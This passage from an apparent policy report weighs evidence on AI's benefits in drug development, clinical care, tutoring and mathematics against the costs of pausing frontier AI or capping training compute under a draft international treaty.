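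A higher phase 1 success rate would still give patients more drugs, though it would not shorten the trials. If the rate rose to the 21 out of 24 that AI companies achieved and nothing else changed, about 14 of every 100 drugs would win approval instead of 8.

### AI in clinics and hospitals

The strongest evidence that AI already helps patients comes from breast cancer screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

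*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, or about one extra cancer for every 700 women. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI, and false alarms were about as common in both groups.

Finding more cancers is useful only if it prevents harm later. The researchers therefore counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and are often aggressive. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports this as a 12% reduction. The arithmetic is correct, but the confidence interval in Sánchez's review runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so chance could easily account for the difference. It is safer to conclude that AI screening was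 no worse on this measure and saved a lot of work. The researchers did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

The MASAI trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its full results in January 2026. Although the researchers had no drug to invent or factory to build, they mostly had to wait to see who developed cancer, and smarter software would not have shortened that wait.

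AI advice in general clinics has a weaker record. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult on top of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checks the medical record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to read a red warning before continuing, but makes all the decisions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors reviewing the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI.

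A more rigorous trial followed at Penda in 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Neither the raw nor the adjusted result shows a clear effect. However, clinicians with AI wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans. The tool cost about four US cents per patient and appeared safe.

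Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit to patients was probably modest. Few patients in either group did badly, which made a small improvement hard to detect. The clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only a fifth of cases.

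Doctors in an earlier trial also gained little from access to GPT-4. Those with it scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. GPT-4's successors are much stronger, but a stronger model helps only if clinicians act on its advice or patients and regulators let it work alone.

Relying on AI can also do harm. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, AI raised the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a separate study, doctors who had routinely used AI found adenomas in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. Sánchez treats this as a warning sign rather than proof, because a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as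 a change in the patients. If the effect is real, clinics that adopt AI will need a way to maintain doctors' skills in case the system fails.

### Can AI cure most diseases in ten years?

These results fall far short of Amodei's forecast that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he has much stronger systems in mind. In the June essay he says that if existing trends continue for another year or two, companies will probably build "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

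Amodei concedes that nobody knows exactly how such systems would speed up medicine, but he expects them to send many more drug candidates into trials. Those drugs would be safer and have larger effects, because the systems would optimise each one better and might understand the biology better. Some would treat diseases that no drug has treated successfully. Researchers might also invent new types of therapy, as they did in recent decades with antibodies and cell therapies.

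More effective drugs would save more lives and reach patients sooner. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Smaller trials recruit faster and cost less, and impressive early results can qualify a drug for accelerated approval.

More drug candidates would help even if each were no better than today's. If ten drugs for a disease enter trials and each has an 8.1% chance of success, there is a 57% chance that at least one wins approval. With twenty drugs, the chance is 82%. These figures assume that the drugs fail independently, which is optimistic. Drugs for the same disease often depend on the same theory of its cause, so they all fail if that theory is wrong.

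The main objection is that trials and delivery limit the speed. An article in ProMarket argues that clinical trials and failures in them account for most of the roughly $2.6 billion it costs to bring a drug to market, and that AI has made almost no difference there so far. Amodei himself says that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process.

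That figure makes the forecast hard to meet under existing rules. At the usual pace, a drug must already be in trials to reach patients by 2031, and must enter trials by 2028 or 2029 to reach them by 2036. AI would have two or three years to find treatments for most major diseases, and nearly all of those treatments would have to work the first time.

Delivery adds more time, especially in poor countries. Agweyu and colleagues note that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. They also report that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had reached the health system. Such patients mostly need better care with existing treatments. AI could help improve that care sooner than it could bring them a new drug, but the Penda trial suggests that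 good advice alone is not enough.

Even Bostrom, who puts great weight on the deaths that a delay would cause, doubts that AI just short of human level will cut death rates quickly. He writes that many medical innovations must go through long trials and then need more time to reach people around the world. He thinks a sudden change in mortality around that time is more likely to be a rise, for example because AI helps someone make a biological weapon. His hopes for much longer lives depend on superintelligence, and his model assumes that death rates drop as soon as it launches successfully. But drugs developed by a superintelligence would at first face the same trials, unless people waived them.

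Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute takes the opposite view in Townhall, arguing that the bottleneck in biomedical discovery may now be computation rather than ideas. Thayer wants the US government to use AI to cure cancer before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Thayer may be right about discovery, but cancer trials average almost 11 years, so a cure that AI designed tomorrow would still be in testing when the term ended. Thayer also asks which diseases AI has cured since Amodei published an optimistic essay in 2024. It has cured none so far, but this is weak evidence against Amodei's forecast, because a new drug needs much longer than two years to get through trials.

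The forecast is more believable for discovering treatments than for curing patients. Ten years might be enough for both if AI-designed drugs are extremely effective and regulators respond quickly. Doing both in five years would require a very different testing system.

### Faster approval

Amodei replies that governments should change the drug approval system. He wants strict rules for the most powerful AI models but worries that existing approval rules will hold back the drugs those models help invent. Regulators designed the approval process assuming that most candidates don't work and many are unsafe. If AI produces a large number of good candidates, he expects the process to become backlogged.

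He asks regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI methods in place of slow experiments, so that companies can use the methods as soon as they work. His suggestions include:

- computer models of how a drug moves through the body and what it does there
- predictions of toxicity that would replace tests on several animal species
- better choice of doses, so that trials need to compare fewer of them
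- synthetic control arms, which use data instead of some of the patients who would otherwise receive a placebo or standard treatment
- surrogate endpoints, early measurements that stand in for a later outcome such as death or dementia

He also wants more flexible forms of accelerated approval for treatments that work extremely well "out of the blue".

The first few changes would mostly shorten the work before and during early trials. Surrogate endpoints could save much more time, particularly for ageing and brain diseases, because researchers would no longer have to wait years for patients to decline. They are also the riskiest of the changes. In the Penda trial, the quality of notes and treatment plans would have been a natural surrogate for patients' health. That quality clearly improved but patients did not clearly do better, so a regulator that had looked only at the paperwork would have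 overestimated the benefit.

Small, fast trials also miss rare side effects. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial with a few hundred people will probably not reveal it. Regulators could accept that risk for a fatal disease with no good treatment, and follow patients closely after approval. The case for accepting it is much weaker for a pill that millions of healthy people would take for decades.

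### What a one-year pause would cost patients

Suppose a drug takes 4.5 years, the middle of the usual range, to get from target to phase 1, and then spends 8.3 years in clinical development, for a total of 12.8 years. If AI halves the time to phase 1 and leaves the trials unchanged, approval comes 2.25 years sooner, which shortens the total by only 18%. Even if discovery were instant, clinical development would still take 8.3 years.

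Suppose governments stopped companies from developing stronger frontier models for one year but let everyone keep using existing ones. The pause would not delay drugs already in trials, or drugs whose designers can halve discovery time with existing AI, as Insilico appears to have done.

The pause matters if the faster method depends on a model that nobody has built yet, because that model would then arrive a year late. Researchers would meanwhile do a year's work at the old speed, leaving 3.5 years' worth, which the new model would let them finish in 1.75 years. Discovery would take 2.75 years instead of 2.25, so the pause would delay the drug by six months and remove a little over a fifth of the time the model would have saved. If researchers could make no progress without the new model, the pause would delay the drug by a full year.

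| Situation when the pause begins | Time saved without a pause | Delay from a one-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| The drug is already in trials | None | None |
| Existing AI can halve discovery time | 2.25 years | None |
| A future model would halve it, and researchers start without it | 2.25 years | 6 months |
| A future model would halve it, and researchers have to wait for it | 2.25 years | 1 year |

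If a future model would make drug discovery k times as fast, a d-year pause in AI development delays a drug by d × (1 − 1/k) years, provided researchers keep working during the pause. This holds as long as the pause is shorter than the time discovery would take without the model. With a tenfold speed-up, a one-year pause delays the drug by about 11 months. However good the model, the delay is never longer than the pause, provided AI progress afterwards continues as it would have done. A halt with no end date could harm patients far more, since they might never get the drugs that only a stronger model could find.

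Even a six-month delay in introducing a drug can mean many deaths. Thayer puts cancer deaths in the United States at roughly 600,000 a year. A drug that prevented a tenth of them would save 60,000 people a year, so a six-month delay would result in about 30,000 deaths in that country alone. Reforms that shortened the drug's trials by six months would save as many lives, and governments could introduce these reforms during a pause.

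## How AI improves education and science

Clinical trials of new drugs are the biggest delay in medicine, but AI can help education and mathematics without them. A pupil can start using an AI tutor today, and a computer can check a mathematical proof soon after somebody writes it. However, a pupil learns little if the AI does all the thinking, and a theorem changes few lives until somebody finds a use for it.

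### How an AI tutor can help or harm

In 1984 the psychologist Benjamin Bloom asked how schools could afford to give every student the benefits of one-to-one tutoring. A good tutor spots a mistake immediately, works out what the student has misunderstood and offers help at the right level. AI can do much of this cheaply.

*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) suggests that getting people to correct a mistake teaches them more than explaining it to them. In the experiment, 400 adults practised setting up equations. After each attempt, some saw the correct answer, some read a standard explanation, some read an AI explanation of their own mistake, and some worked towards the answer with an AI tutor that asked guiding questions. Those with the tutor corrected 64% of their errors and then scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on a test than people who had read either kind of explanation.

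A standard deviation (SD) is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average. A gain of 0.24 SD would move a student from the middle of a group to about the 59th percentile. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a median gain of 0.10 SD across 747 randomised trials of educational programmes, so 0.24 SD is a good result, though tests that closely match what students practised tend to show larger gains.

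AI can also do the student's work. In a simple model by Contractor and Reyes, a student divides effort between researching and writing an essay, and learns from both. AI makes the research more productive, because the student can ask it for explanations. But once AI writes the essay, the student's own effort no longer improves the result. The student then puts less effort into both research and writing, and learns less. Whether AI helps overall depends on which effect is larger.

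### Learning once the AI is gone

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students practising mathematics. Some used GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot, some used a version that gave hints instead of solutions, and others had no AI. Practice grades were 48% higher with the chatbot and 127% higher with the hints than without AI. In a later exam taken without AI, students who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The hints prevented most of this harm, but students who had received them made no gain in the exam comparable to their gain in practice.

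Contractor and Reyes got a better result from an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About half were allowed to use GPT-4o. These students scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD) than the others on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 SD), but that smaller lead could be due to chance. Some students broke the rules during the first test, which might account for about a fifth of the initial gain.

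Most of the undergraduates who used AI asked it to explain things. The 9% who just had it write for them handed in much better essays but had no advantage a week later. This group was small, and its members chose how to use the tool, so they may have differed from the others from the start. In Turkey, the chatbot had the homework questions programmed into it, which made copying answers unusually easy.

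The students who had studied without AI guessed that it would have raised their score in the second test by 25.5 percentage points, over six times the real effect of 3.9 points. Those who had been free to use it guessed 3.0 points. Surveys that ask students how much AI would help them may therefore exaggerate the benefit.

### AI with a teacher or tutor

The best-known success comes from Benin City in Nigeria, where De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues ran a six-week after-school programme for the World Bank. First-year senior secondary students attended twelve 90-minute sessions and practised English with a GPT-4 chatbot while teachers guided them. The students scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than the comparison group, and 0.31 higher on a broader test that also covered AI and digital skills. According to The Decoder, they also did better in other subjects in their final exams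 months later.

The researchers chose the participants at random from students who had volunteered, so the comparison was fair. But the students who got the AI also got 18 hours of extra supervised lessons. The trial therefore shows that the combination worked, but not how much of the gain came from the AI.

Greg Kestin and colleagues at Harvard compared an AI tutor with good classroom teaching. They built the tutor on the same principles as their active-learning classes in introductory physics, where students solve problems together. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) reports that students learned significantly more with the tutor than in class, and in less time. Harvard physics students are unusually motivated, however, so less motivated students might gain less.

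AI can also help tutors teach. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that suggests replies to online mathematics tutors, who can use, edit or ignore them. They randomly assigned 783 tutors to work with or without it. The tutors taught more than 1,000 American pupils from schools with many low-income families. With the tool, 66% of pupils passed the short test at the end of a lesson, compared with 62% without it. The gain was larger for pupils of low-rated tutors, 65% of whom passed with the tool and 56% without it. The tool costs about $20 per tutor per year.

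The gain over a school year may be tiny. Wang and colleagues roughly estimate that a full year with the tool would raise pupils' scores on their standard mathematics test by 0.024 standard deviations, though the trial was not designed to measure this. A pupil can pass more end-of-lesson tests without doing much better in a broad exam.

### Trials with newer models

The largest recent trial took place in summer 2026. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) gave 2,383 people practice tests for the GRE, an American exam for entry to graduate school. Between two tests, each person spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with an expert human tutor, or watching unrelated videos. People with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or one and a half to two extra correct answers out of 27. On average, the AI tutors did 0.58 points worse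 than the human tutors, a difference small enough for the researchers to call them equivalent.

The researchers established equivalence for the mathematics section and for both sections combined, but not for the verbal section alone. Nobody in the trial practised GRE questions without help, so some of the gain may have come from practice rather than tutoring. The students took the second test straight after the lesson. Handshake AI, which funded the work, invited them through its own platform.

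English schools ran a longer trial under more ordinary conditions. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, randomly assigned pupils aged about 13 to 15 to revise science for half an hour a week, either with an AI platform called Medly or however they liked. After four weeks the Medly group scored 13.95 out of 35 and the others 11.39, a difference of 0.33 SD. But only 644 of the 929 pupils who started took the final test, and more dropped out of the group without Medly. If the pupils who left were unusually weak or strong, the estimate could be too high or too low.

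| Trial | AI | Result | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4, ordinary chatbot | 17% lower exam grades | Same session |
| De Simone and colleagues | GPT-4, with teachers | 0.23 SD higher in English | End of six weeks; other subjects months later |
| Wang and colleagues | Suggestions for human tutors | 4 percentage points more pupils passed | Same lesson |
| Contractor and Reyes | GPT-4o | 0.28 SD higher, then 0.21 SD | One week |
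| Northcutt and colleagues | 13 AI tutors | 6 percentage points more improvement than with videos | Same session |
| Harrison and colleagues | Medly | 0.33 SD higher | End of four weeks |

Attempts to combine such trials give very different averages. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (Fan, Ke and colleagues, 2026) puts the average benefit at 0.50 SD across 36 university studies, but it includes non-randomised studies and students' ratings of themselves. Contractor and Reyes get a more believable average of 0.19 SD from 14 other experiments on AI and test scores. A third analysis reported a positive effect of ChatGPT, but the journal withdrew it, according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*.

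### Long-term effects

Good evidence about the lasting effects of AI tutors is scarce. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research and found that few studies check whether students remember what they learned or can apply it elsewhere.

The longest study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), covers 26,811 secondary students in one Chinese county over 30 months. It compared how students' scores changed after they started using AI with how scores changed among students who never did. Homework scores rose by 18%, and the time per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes. But scores in monthly exams without AI fell by 20% within six months. Scores in the entrance exams for high school and college fell by 24% and 18%, and these losses took about two years to develop fully.

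These students were not randomly assigned to use AI. Some might have turned to it because they were already losing interest in school, and this method would then attribute their whole decline to AI. The losses also call for caution because they are much larger than those in most experiments. Still, the pattern fits students handing over their work to AI. About 80% of AI users finished their homework exceptionally fast and got high marks for it, and they account for most of the loss. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little.

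Randomised studies support a milder version of this finding. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people, who gave up more easily and did worse on their own after having AI help. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a university course on mathematical proofs in which 75 students got an AI assistant earlier than 78 others. Their homework improved by 2.56 points, but they did no better in the next exam, averaging 70.0 against the others' 71.5.

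In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, an official whose team funds trials of educational AI wonders whether people in the field are overlooking the main issue. Researchers mostly test tools designed for teaching, while most students simply open a chatbot. AI can clearly help people learn, but its effect on a generation of students could still be negative.

### Solving problems that people have stated

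Scientists choose a problem, solve it, test the answer in the real world and put it to use. AI has made the most progress at solving problems already stated precisely, especially in mathematics.

In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level math problems, but it was hard to tell without expert review whether the proofs were correct (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). In May, another OpenAI model solved an 80-year-old problem about distances between points, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. By August, an internal version of GPT-6 Astra had produced new results on ten more problems. Finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The model also wrote each proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so nobody had to wait for experts to look for mistakes.

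Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it tried without success. In October, OpenAI made a much larger release of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on more than 370 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

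A 9% success rate means about eleven attempts for each success. That is fine when attempts are quick and a computer can reject the failures, but an experimental scientist who needed eleven two-year attempts would spend 22 years on them.

AI is also very good at theoretical physics when the question is clear. In *TheoPhysEval*, published in October 2026, Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which might take a world expert up to a day. It got 49 right, for under $3 each on average. The researchers at first marked several of its answers wrong, then discovered that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

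People chose the problems in all these cases, and their choice accounts for much of the value. Mathematicians care about a proof of an old conjecture because generations of them decided the conjecture was important. When Anthropic used Claude to find weaknesses in cryptography, people had decided what the model should look for and what would count as a worthwhile result. Their prompts included the line "we are not looking for low hanging fruit", according to Willison.

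### From a theorem to a use

In November 2026, OpenAI released a proof about matrix multiplication, one of the most common calculations in computing. Matrices are grids of numbers, and the method taught in schools takes about n³ steps to multiply two grids with n rows and n columns. Over decades, researchers had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. The new proof shows that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, so the best method takes about n^2.25 steps, as Andreas Maier explained in an article that month.

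The proof answers a major question in computer science, but it may not make anybody's computer faster, even though engineers and AI companies multiply matrices constantly. The exponent describes only how the work grows as the matrices become very large. If the new method took a million times n^2.25 steps, for example, it would beat the school method only when n was above 100 million, and a matrix that size has ten quadrillion entries. Programmers have never used the earlier record-breaking methods for a similar reason.

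Some discoveries could have practical effects sooner. The August results included one on lattice cryptography, a family of methods for protecting data. Companies can change software quickly, so a cryptography result can improve or weaken security within months. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that stronger mathematics could speed up medicine and engineering, which is plausible but still a forecast.

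Ordinary businesses have been slow to benefit from AI's new abilities. Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, complains in Mint that AI can tackle some of the hardest problems in mathematics while his own bank still lacks a chatbot that can sort out a funds transfer. This is only one anecdote, but he makes a fair point about the gap between what the best models can do and how most companies use them.

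AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists need these shapes to understand how proteins work, and finding one by experiment can take months or years. By the time two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, more than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold 2, according to the prize announcement. That figure does not measure benefits to patients. AlphaFold spread quickly because biologists already had uses for the shapes and DeepMind released its predictions for free.

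AlphaFold also depended on slow experiments. It learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over about half a century. In fields without such a collection, somebody has to create the data first.

Like medicine, other fields have to wait for experiments. It can take years to find out whether a new material wears out, and Strömberg and colleagues could see the full loss in entrance exams only after two years. Harrison and colleagues add that an AI product may change so much during a trial that the results apply to a version nobody uses any more. Faster progress in AI makes this problem worse.

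### Costs to researchers

For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, published in October 2026, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, and almost all of them answered before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. The survey measures expectations, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. But if many early-career mathematicians do leave, fewer people will be able to choose good problems and understand AI-generated proofs.

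Those who stay may also learn less. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which software developers used AI to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools, and then scored substantially worse on a test without it. In another study they cite, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Experts may already know enough to learn from AI's drafts, while beginners, who need the practice most, might do better to write their own.

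AI may also narrow what scientists study. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Hao, Xu, Li and Evans analysed tens of millions of papers and found that scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, but the range of topics shrank by about 5%. AI works best where plenty of data exists, so it can draw researchers towards questions that are already popular. The study mostly covered AI that predates the latest models, and scientists who adopt AI may differ from others in many other ways.

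Narrowing does not always happen. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students with AI wrote essays no more alike than those of students without it. The October manuscripts covered hundreds of problems, including many that mathematicians might never have had time to attempt. If research takes little enough effort, people can study unfashionable questions, provided somebody thinks to ask them.

### Which models produced the gains

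Most of the measured benefits in education came from models that are now old or small. The trials in Nigeria and at the American college used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which came out in 2023 and 2024. Fan and colleagues found no significant difference in learning between studies that used GPT-3.5 and those that used GPT-4, although GPT-4 was much more capable.

Northcutt and colleagues offer the best comparison of recent models as tutors. Gemma 4 31B, a small model that anyone can download, produced gains equivalent to those from human tutors at about seven cents per session. People learned about as much from Gemini 3.5 Flash as from GPT-5.5 Pro, which cost $21.24 per session, for a twentieth of the price. People sent more messages to tutors that replied quickly, and in mathematics those who sent more messages tended to learn more. This may be why the most capable model did not produce the largest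 gains. Better models might still help with harder subjects or longer courses, which this trial did not cover.

In mathematics, however, each new generation of models has solved problems that earlier ones could not. The results since May came from the strongest models available or from models not yet public. Most came from general-purpose AI. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model behind the May result was not trained specifically for mathematics.

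| Gain | AI responsible | Status of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Better English in Nigeria | GPT-4 | Public since 2023 |
| GRE tutoring as good as a person's | Several models, including Gemma 4 31B | Public |
| Protein structures | AlphaFold 2 | Public since 2021 |
| Ten results in mathematics, August 2026 | Early version of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 |
| Physics calculations, October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Public |
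| Progress on more than 370 problems, October 2026 | A stronger OpenAI model | Unreleased when OpenAI posted the results |

A restriction on new models would therefore delay discoveries in mathematics and theoretical physics much more than improvements in teaching. If companies had stopped developing stronger models at the start of 2026, students could still have had nearly all the benefits that these trials measured, but mathematicians would not yet have most of the year's proofs.

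## Which benefits would survive a restriction

Many supporters of a restriction think people can keep most of AI's benefits and avoid its worst dangers. They want companies to stop building ever more general systems, while scientists keep developing narrow AI and everyone keeps using existing general models. If this works, patients, students and scientists would lose fairly little, but they would lose much more if the abilities that make AI useful also make it dangerous.

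### The claim that benefits and dangers come apart

The Future of Life Institute thinks people can get the vast majority of what they want from AI, including better health, scientific breakthroughs and customised education, without runaway general systems. It argues that developers can already do a lot by giving existing general models specialised training. It criticises companies for investing mainly in systems that could replace people in as many sectors as possible, and relatively little in solving specific problems.

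Yudkowsky and Soares are more concerned with people who are dying now. They write that researchers can continue working on gene therapy and cancer vaccines, and that narrow AI can speed up that work. For people who would die before the cures arrive, they recommend preserving the brain after death in the hope that doctors can one day revive the person. They reason that any AI able to offer immortality could almost surely restore somebody from a well-preserved brain. They add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in severe danger for a chance of a cure.

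Brain preservation is by far the least certain of these benefits. Nobody has ever revived a person from a preserved brain, and nobody knows whether existing methods keep enough of the brain's structure to make that possible. Revival might also require the kind of AI that a restriction forbids. Gene therapy and cancer vaccines are much more likely to help patients, though they may arrive too late for many.

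Rodriguez adds that people have barely begun to use existing models, which could still transform science, medicine and the economy. The drug industry offers some evidence of this. Buntz (2026), in *why 69% of life sciences firms can’t measure AI’s impact*, reports a poll that the Pistoia Alliance, an industry group, took at a conference of about 300 leaders. While 54% said that teams writing regulatory documents benefited most from AI, only 1% saw value in the wet lab, where scientists work with cells and chemicals. Christian Baber of the Pistoia Alliance says most big drug companies have an AI platform but do not use it throughout the business. Wider use could therefore bring more benefits from the same models, though it may not help much in the wet lab, where the 1% figure may partly reflect what these models cannot do.

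### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* shows what separating benefits from dangers might involve in practice. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, drafted it for a coalition led by the United States and China. The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations it takes to train a model:

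- Up to 10^22 operations, developers need no approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, they must hand over their code and data for review, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal.
- Developers may train a model that predates the treaty further, but with no more than 10^23 operations.

Sixteen H100s, the Nvidia chips that the industry uses as a yardstick, can perform 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. The cap is low by current standards. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3 × 10^24 operations in 2024, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that ten models would exceed 10^26 by 2026.

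The treaty would let people keep running existing models (inference). Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a declared data centre, where inspectors could check that nobody was training a forbidden model. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing inference. But if inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and people would lose the existing AI services that ran on them.

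A cap on training would not last long by itself. The number of operations needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would fit under the cap in a little over four years. The drafters therefore also restrict research on better training methods for general models, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. They accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to keep the cap effective.

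Researchers could still work on diagnosis, drug discovery, new materials and other specific applications, provided the work did not advance AI's general cognitive abilities. The treaty's technical body could also exempt medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests, even above the cap. Either the United States or China could veto an exemption.

### Three systems under the treaty

A university could train a model to predict how proteins bind to possible drugs without anyone's permission if training took fewer than 10^22 operations. A larger model would need approval, and a team with an original design would have to wait until officials added its techniques to the list. A drug company would also have to show the treaty's staff its training data, which might include trade secrets or patients' records. The draft has safeguards against leaks, but some companies would probably keep their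 models small to avoid the review. So most protein models would still be built, but the largest and most original ones would come later.

A tutoring app that runs on an existing model could continue almost unchanged. Its developers could freely rewrite its instructions and train the model further on good lessons, within the limit of 10^23 operations. Students would not get tutors based on stronger models, but most of the gains researchers have measured came from old or small models. Prices might fall more slowly. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. Better chips and algorithms probably explain much of this, and the treaty would stop most research on both.

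The treaty would be hardest on a company that wanted to train a new general model for drug research, one that could read papers, write code, plan experiments and choose targets. A model trained with 10^26 operations would exceed the cap a hundredfold, and the draft treats any unauthorised training above the cap as an attempt to build superintelligence. The company could apply for a medical exception, but inspectors would have good reason to refuse, because a model with all these skills could probably do AI research as well. The company's best option would be to train an existing general model further on biology and chemistry. Patients would have to wait for any drugs that only a more capable model could help find.

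### Where the separation is weakest

Science depends on general models more than the claim suggests. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, found that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised tools such as AlphaFold. The biologists use language models for tasks such as reviewing literature, writing and coding. An acknowledgement does not show how much a tool contributed, and tidying a paragraph matters much less than predicting a protein's shape. But general models also produced most of this year's AI results in mathematics.

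AI models have begun to make discoveries in biology too, though their importance is unclear. Biologists at Anthropic asked Claude to search a DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside an unusual enzyme, and Amodei suspects it belongs to a new gene-editing mechanism. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

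Nobody yet knows what the sequences do, and outside experts called the finding preliminary. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who used Claude extensively for his doctoral research in Copenhagen, says his unpublished work describes essentially the same thing. If so, the agents made the finding quickly, but he had made it before them.

Supporters of a restriction can reply that scientists would keep the models that did this work and lose only their successors. That loss would be large in mathematics but perhaps smaller in drug development. In Buntz (2026), *Cradle's CEO on the AI agent boom*, Stef van Grieken, who runs the protein-design software company Cradle, explains that AI has helped programmers so quickly because a coding agent can run a program, read the error and try again within minutes, while a drug has to go through a long list of slow and expensive steps. In drug development, AI has so far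 helped most clearly with documents, data and operations. At the drug company Novo Nordisk, for example, AI takes minutes to draft clinical study reports that used to take a team of writers weeks.

#### Narrow tools can be dangerous

Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two AI models trained on DNA, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs killed *E. coli*, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Such viruses might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics. But someone could also adapt a fairly small biological model to design toxins, and a cap on training operations might not cover a model that small.

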